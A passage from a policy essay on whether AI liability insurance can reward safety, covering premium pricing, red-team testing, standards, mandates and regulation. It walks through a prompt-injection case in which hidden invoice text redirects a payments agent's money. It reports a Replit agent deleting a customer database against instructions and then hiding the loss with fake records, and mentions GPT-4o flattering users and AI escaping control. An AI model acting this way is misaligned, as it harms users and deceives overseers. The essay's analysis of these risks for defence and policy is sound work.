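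Insurance could still reduce this danger indirectly, because the same precaution may prevent accidents of very different sizes. An insurer with a $20 billion limit might require controls that stop an AI system from copying itself onto other companies' computers. Its aim would be to avoid paying for an expensive cyberattack, but the same controls might also keep a system from escaping human control. The insurer would have no financial reason to pay for a precaution that helped only after an AI system had done $20 billion of damage.

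## Could insurers price AI risk well enough to restore the incentive?

Dropping an AI exclusion may make some customers less careful, because the insurer goes back to paying for their accidents. It restores the incentive for safety only if premiums fall as a customer's AI gets safer, or if the insurer turns away customers who skip important precautions. To do either, the insurer needs information about the AI. According to a 2025 Geneva Association assessment cited by CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to judge whether they can cover a new risk, and has difficulty with five more. CSIS expects those failures to be easier to fix once insurers can see what AI their customers are running.

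### What an insurer would need to know

Trout and colleagues describe how an insurer could judge an AI agent. The insurer would ask whether the agent deals with the public, whether it acts or only recommends, how often a person checks its work, and which tools it can use. It would also find out whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain the main safeguards, such as the "rule of two". This rule allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and acting on the outside world, for example by sending email. An agent with all three could read a criminal's hidden instruction and send them private files. Leung and colleagues think such systems need better controls before anyone insures them.

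The answers feed into a price. In simplified form, Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = cost of an incident × chance of an incident per use × amount of use × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments reflect the system's design, the customer's industry and the danger that many customers will claim at once.

Insurers can already estimate some of these terms. They know roughly what a data breach costs, and an AI provider could count how often a customer uses its model, much as a device in a car records how someone drives. The chance of an incident is harder to estimate because there are few past claims, so Trout and colleagues would use tests. In a performance evaluation, the tester gives the agent ordinary work and counts its mistakes. In red teaming, the tester attacks the agent to see how much damage a criminal could do. When several agents work together, the tester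 can also corrupt one and see whether the others spread the error.

Trout sees this as an advantage over nuclear power, because testers can attack a working AI system cheaply but can't do the same to a reactor. The advantage is real for common failures but small for rare disasters. If 1,000 simulated attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attacks would succeed. The expected loss per attempt could then be as high as $3,000 if a successful attack would cost $1 million, and $300 million if it would cost $100 billion. A real attacker might also use a method that nobody had tested.

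### A safeguard that may or may not lower the premium

Suppose a small company's AI agent reads the invoices that suppliers email to its clients, then pays them. A criminal could hide instructions in an invoice that make the agent send the money elsewhere, which is called prompt injection. Each year there is a 10% chance that a criminal tries this, and the attempt has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the company owes its clients $5 million but has only $1 million of assets. Its expected liability is $100,000 a year.

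For $35,000 a year, the company could redesign the agent so that text in an invoice can't change what the agent does. CaMeL, a technique that Trout and colleagues mention, works this way. Staff might still set it up badly, so suppose that 5% of attempts would succeed. The expected liability would fall to $25,000 a year. The redesign would prevent $75,000 of expected harm a year, more than twice its cost. The table shows the choice from the company's side, assuming that any policy pays the whole loss and costs $100,000 a year before discounts.

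| What the insurer does | Company's yearly saving from the redesign | Saving minus the $35,000 cost | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes the loss | $15,000 (its own expected losses fall) | −$20,000 | No |
| Charges by revenue and industry only | Nothing | −$35,000 | No |
| Gives a 25% discount | $25,000 | −$10,000 | No |
| Gives a 40% discount | $40,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Prices the full reduction in risk | $75,000 | $40,000 | Yes |

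If an insurer sets premiums by revenue and industry, this company has even less reason to buy the redesign than it does under an exclusion. Insurance gives it more reason than an exclusion only if θ is above 0.2, and θ has to be about 0.47 for the redesign to pay for itself. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear premiums differ by up to about 40% depending on engineers' findings. A typical cyber discount would therefore be too small here.

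The insurer doesn't have to price the risk very accurately, though. Tests can show that the redesign cuts the success rate of attacks from 20% to 5%, but not how often criminals will try. If the insurer thinks they will try half as often as they really do, it charges $50,000 without the redesign and $12,500 with it. The company saves $37,500, which still covers the cost of the redesign.

A careless question on an application form could do more damage. If the insurer asks only whether the agent has protection against prompt injection, the company can buy a $5,000 filter that looks for suspicious wording and truthfully answer yes. A creative attacker can get around such filters, but the company would already have its discount and would have no reason to buy the redesign as well.

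The insurer could instead refuse to cover the company unless it adopted the redesign. The company would then pay a total of $60,000 a year for the redesign and a fair premium, compared with an expected loss of $20,000 if it went uninsured. It would agree if being insured was worth another $40,000 a year to it, perhaps because its clients insist on insurance.

If outside testers charged $5,000 a quarter, testing would cost $20,000 a year, half of the redesign's $40,000 net benefit. For a company with a tenth of this risk, the redesign would prevent only $7,500 of losses a year, less than the tests would cost. Trout and colleagues hope to reduce costs by automating tests and by getting data from cloud companies and model providers, such as which model a customer uses and whether it has switched off a content filter. That could make small policies worth pricing properly, but a model provider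 may be reluctant to share records that show its own model was at fault.

### How long does a rating last?

Most policies run for a year, and AI can change a lot in that time. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would make it eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy. Suppliers also change the models behind their customers' products. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found that it flattered people and reinforced delusions. A chatbot running on GPT-4o might have passed a safety test before the update and failed the same test after it.

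A customer can also become riskier without changing anything. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Mozilla used it to ship 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer that had rated a customer's software as secure in March would have had good reason to reassess it.

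Retesting every quarter would catch some of these changes and make it harder for a company to turn on a slow, expensive safeguard only for its yearly test. But some safeguards need retesting less than others. The filter in the example works only against attacks that its makers anticipated, while the redesign should keep working when criminals find new wording. Michigan's insurers could similarly reward the second wall of a fuel tank without knowing exactly when the tank would leak. Insurers will probably set better prices if they give the largest discounts for safeguards that don't depend on predicting specific failures.

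### Standards and incident records

Fire insurers have solved a slower-moving version of this problem. An American rating system scores each community from 0 to 105.5 on its fire department, water supply and emergency communications, and property insurers charge less where the score is higher. Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents. Four published standards could contribute to one, but their requirements differ greatly. The table compares what they require a company to do about hallucinations, the false answers AI systems sometimes give.

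| Standard | Requirement on hallucinations | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Define and document how the company checks its system, with no mention of hallucinations | Every few years |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary advice to measure and reduce them | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Check outputs in general, by any method | Not known |
| AIUC-1 | Use specific safeguards and pass outside tests | Every quarter |

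Judged by its design, AIUC-1 is the most useful of the four standards, because it sets a score to reach and changes often enough to keep up. However, the AI insurer AIUC maintains it and employs Trout and several of the other people who made the comparison. They disclose this, and they also say that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the others. Its value depends on whether certified companies have fewer or smaller claims, and there has been little time to find out because AIUC-1 came out only in 2025.

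Incident records are less developed than standards. AI companies keep detailed logs of their own failures, but outsiders mostly rely on public reports, which rarely include what an incident cost. Some failures are also hard to notice. A Replit coding agent deleted a customer's database despite an instruction to change nothing, then created about 4,000 fake records that hid the loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating likely losses instead from records of how an agent behaves, where a company uses it and which customers it could harm.

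Pooling claims data would help every insurer. American doctors and insurers pooled malpractice claims over anesthesia, and the lessons helped sharply reduce deaths. Antitrust law doesn't stop American insurers from sharing claims data, so Trout and colleagues blame competition for the lack of sharing in new markets. They think AI data goes out of date too fast to be worth keeping secret. Even so, they doubt that companies will voluntarily report embarrassing near misses, and want governments to make them report severe incidents.

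### Will insurers do the work?

Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers mostly won't price AI risk well enough to restore the incentive. They expect AI insurers to charge by a company's size and industry, as most cyber insurers did, because those facts are cheap to check and enough to keep an insurer solvent. In the formula, insurers would use the company's own amount of business and industry, but an average for everything about the AI itself. Insurers that want a share of a growing market will also be tempted to skip expensive technical checks.

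Schwarcz and Wolff add that experts don't agree on how to make AI secure, so insurers don't know what to reward. In a 2025 Accenture survey, only 20% of companies were confident they could protect their generative AI from cyberattacks. AI claims are also spread across several kinds of insurance, which makes it harder for any one team to build expertise. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance, which a few insurers have sold for years.

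One of their own figures is evidence against this. In a 2025 IBM study, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI system, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI (rules about who can use a system and what it can reach). An insurer could ask about access controls as easily as cyber insurers ask about multi-factor authentication. The figure doesn't show how many companies without a breach also lacked these controls, so an insurer can't use it to decide how large a discount to give. But it suggests that insurers could insist on some easy improvements.

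Trout accepts that pricing each company's technology will be hard, but replies that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth. Trout also points out that a government agency would face the same problem. Trout and colleagues add that insured German companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by about 250%. Insurance may not explain the difference, because companies that buy cyber insurance may differ from those that don't in many other ways.

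Lior made an early case for using insurance to regulate AI and has also studied AI policies, in *E/Insuring the AI Age* (2025), but doubts that AI needs a separate kind of policy. Lior told Insurance Business that malpractice insurance can cover the result when a doctor uses AI, and that technology and cyber policies can do the same for software companies. Building on existing policies would keep victims covered and reach small businesses that would never buy a separate one. But a malpractice insurer mainly knows about doctors, so it might take years to start charging less for safer AI. Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger argument on that point.

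Gabriel Weil, a law professor, stresses liability more than pricing. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about frontier models, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. A liability insurer saves nothing by preventing harm that its customer would never have to pay for. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Weil would also let courts award extra damages after a near miss, to reflect how much worse it could have been.

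The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and liability for AI caused harms* warns that strict liability would make compensating injured people through insurance substantially more expensive. This is a serious objection for common, minor injuries, where expenses could take up much of each premium. It matters less for catastrophes, where a higher premium would make developers face more of the risk they create.

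Several participants in this debate would gain from a larger insurance market, including Trout's employer. Trout's co-authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Weil is another co-author, so the replies aren't fully independent. Lior is an academic, but the broker WTW published a long interview with Lior as part of its research program (*AI liability in practice*, 2026). Schwarcz and Wolff are university professors and have no obvious financial interest in the outcome.

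### Comparing the remedies

Several proposals would do more than wait for insurers to improve. In the earlier model, an insurance payment of q adds θq to a firm's stake, so even a large policy adds almost nothing if its premium is insensitive. The table shows the two effects separately.

| Remedy | Effect on premium sensitivity (θ) | Whose money it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion that lapses when a customer meets set conditions | Strong reward for reaching the standard, none for exceeding it | The insurer's, once cover returns |
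| Certified standards | Raises θ if certified customers really have fewer losses | Nobody's |
| Compulsory cover | None by itself | The insurer's, up to the required limit |
| Industry mutual | Could be high, because members understand the technology | Other members' |
| Forced pool of insurers | Could be high, but the pool would know less than a mutual | Many insurers' |
| State backstop with risk-based charges | Depends on how well the government measures risk | Taxpayers' |
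| Catastrophe bonds | Rises only if investors can judge the risk | Investors' |

The smallest change from current practice would be for the insurer to keep its standard exclusion but suspend it while the customer holds a valid certificate. The bill-paying company would then have a reason to buy the redesign. But the company could let its certificate expire without anyone noticing until a client had lost $5 million. The insurer would refuse to pay, and the client could recover at most $1 million. Regular checks during the year would protect clients better than a check after the loss.

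With a catastrophe bond, investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. A developer would have to pay more interest if investors thought its models were dangerous, so the interest rate could work like a risk-based premium. But investors know far less about the models than the developer does, and would need the same tests and audits as an insurer. The bonds are also expensive because investors have to put up the full amount of cover in advance. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of the cover in cyber insurance.

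A state backstop can cover losses that would bankrupt any insurer, but its effect on safety depends on how the government charges for it. The American oil spill fund raises most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, regardless of how careful the company is. Trout considers such funds the worst form of insurance for encouraging safety unless they come with strict regulation. The government could set better charges for AI than for oil because it can run classified tests of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government share summary scores from these tests with private insurers.

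### A broad mandate or a deep one?

Compulsory insurance would overcome judgment-proof firms' reluctance to buy cover, but Trout argues that a badly designed requirement would achieve little. Trout's example is a requirement that many developers and deployers insure against a wide range of harms, with limits of around $100 million. Under it, insurers would compete for this business, put little work into each customer, and wait to learn about the risk from claims. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest AI companies would meet the requirement through their own captive insurers.

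Trout's preferred design applies only to the few developers of the most capable models, and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and the insurer couldn't exclude biological weapons, nuclear weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a high financial strength rating, and captives that insure only their owner wouldn't count. *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits, which wouldn't be enough under Trout's design.

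Insurers told Trout that they might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% typically for cyber insurance. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. A strict mandate might then force developers to stop work however safe their models were, which Trout does not want.

Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, with the threat of a mandatory pool if they didn't. The mutual should be cheaper because it would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from them, an idea Trout takes from programs in the nuclear industry. In the pool, the government would make insurance companies share the risk. Trout expects the pool to charge more than the mutual and prevent less harm, but still to do better than competing insurers.

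If a $2 billion policy cost 6% to 10% of its limit, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year, or less than 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. That price would barely affect a large developer's incentives, as in the earlier example of a $20 billion policy. The mandate would work mainly through the insurer's right to refuse coverage. A large developer can ignore an insurer's safety demands when insurance is optional. If it needed the policy to operate, it would have to meet those demands, and the insurer would in effect be issuing licenses.

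This could greatly improve safety if the insurer made good demands. An insurer with $2 billion to lose would have reason to hire experts and require tests, but less reason to care whether a disaster cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Trout suspects that developers and insurers wouldn't do much more even if the limit were higher. That may be true of securing a model against theft, but probably not of planning for the worst accidents.

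### What the law requires so far

Recent laws have done more to make developers disclose risks than insure or pay for them. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53, the reporting law that California's governor signed in September 2025, limits financial penalties to $1 million. At its recent rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, a liability bill, a year earlier.

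The European Commission has also stepped back from liability by withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, which aimed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The European Parliament declined in 2025 to challenge the withdrawal, according to Riedenstein. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report severe incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of this information will go only to regulators, so insurers can't use it to set prices.

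Connecticut plans to start licensing independent organizations to check AI systems in July 2027, which could give insurers better information. Under some proposals for such licenses, courts would also presume that a company took reasonable care if its product passed the check. Insurers would like the certainty, but the company would have less to lose from an accident. If the check was poor or out of date, a certified company could become less careful than an uncertified one. Trout and colleagues warn against giving companies complete immunity in return for a certificate.

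### The case for direct regulation

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance will change how companies protect their AI. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests now, even though regulators will make mistakes. They cite cybersecurity as a warning against waiting, because the American government held a meeting on cyber insurance in 2012 but didn't pass a reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022.

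Regulation doesn't depend on θ, because a government could order the bill-paying company to redesign its agent whether or not any insurer offered a discount. It could also require precautions against harm that victims can't sue over, or harm that would cost far more than any policy would pay. But the government would need to know that the redesign works, and its rules might take longer to change than an insurer's yearly policy. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers.

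Trout worries that successful private insurers could leave the government without its own expertise. But insurers could also help the government by trying out standards that lawmakers later make compulsory, as happened with airbags. Mandatory incident reports are the best place to start, because insurers with access to them could set premiums that reflect safety more closely, and regulators could learn which precautions to require from companies that no insurer will cover.
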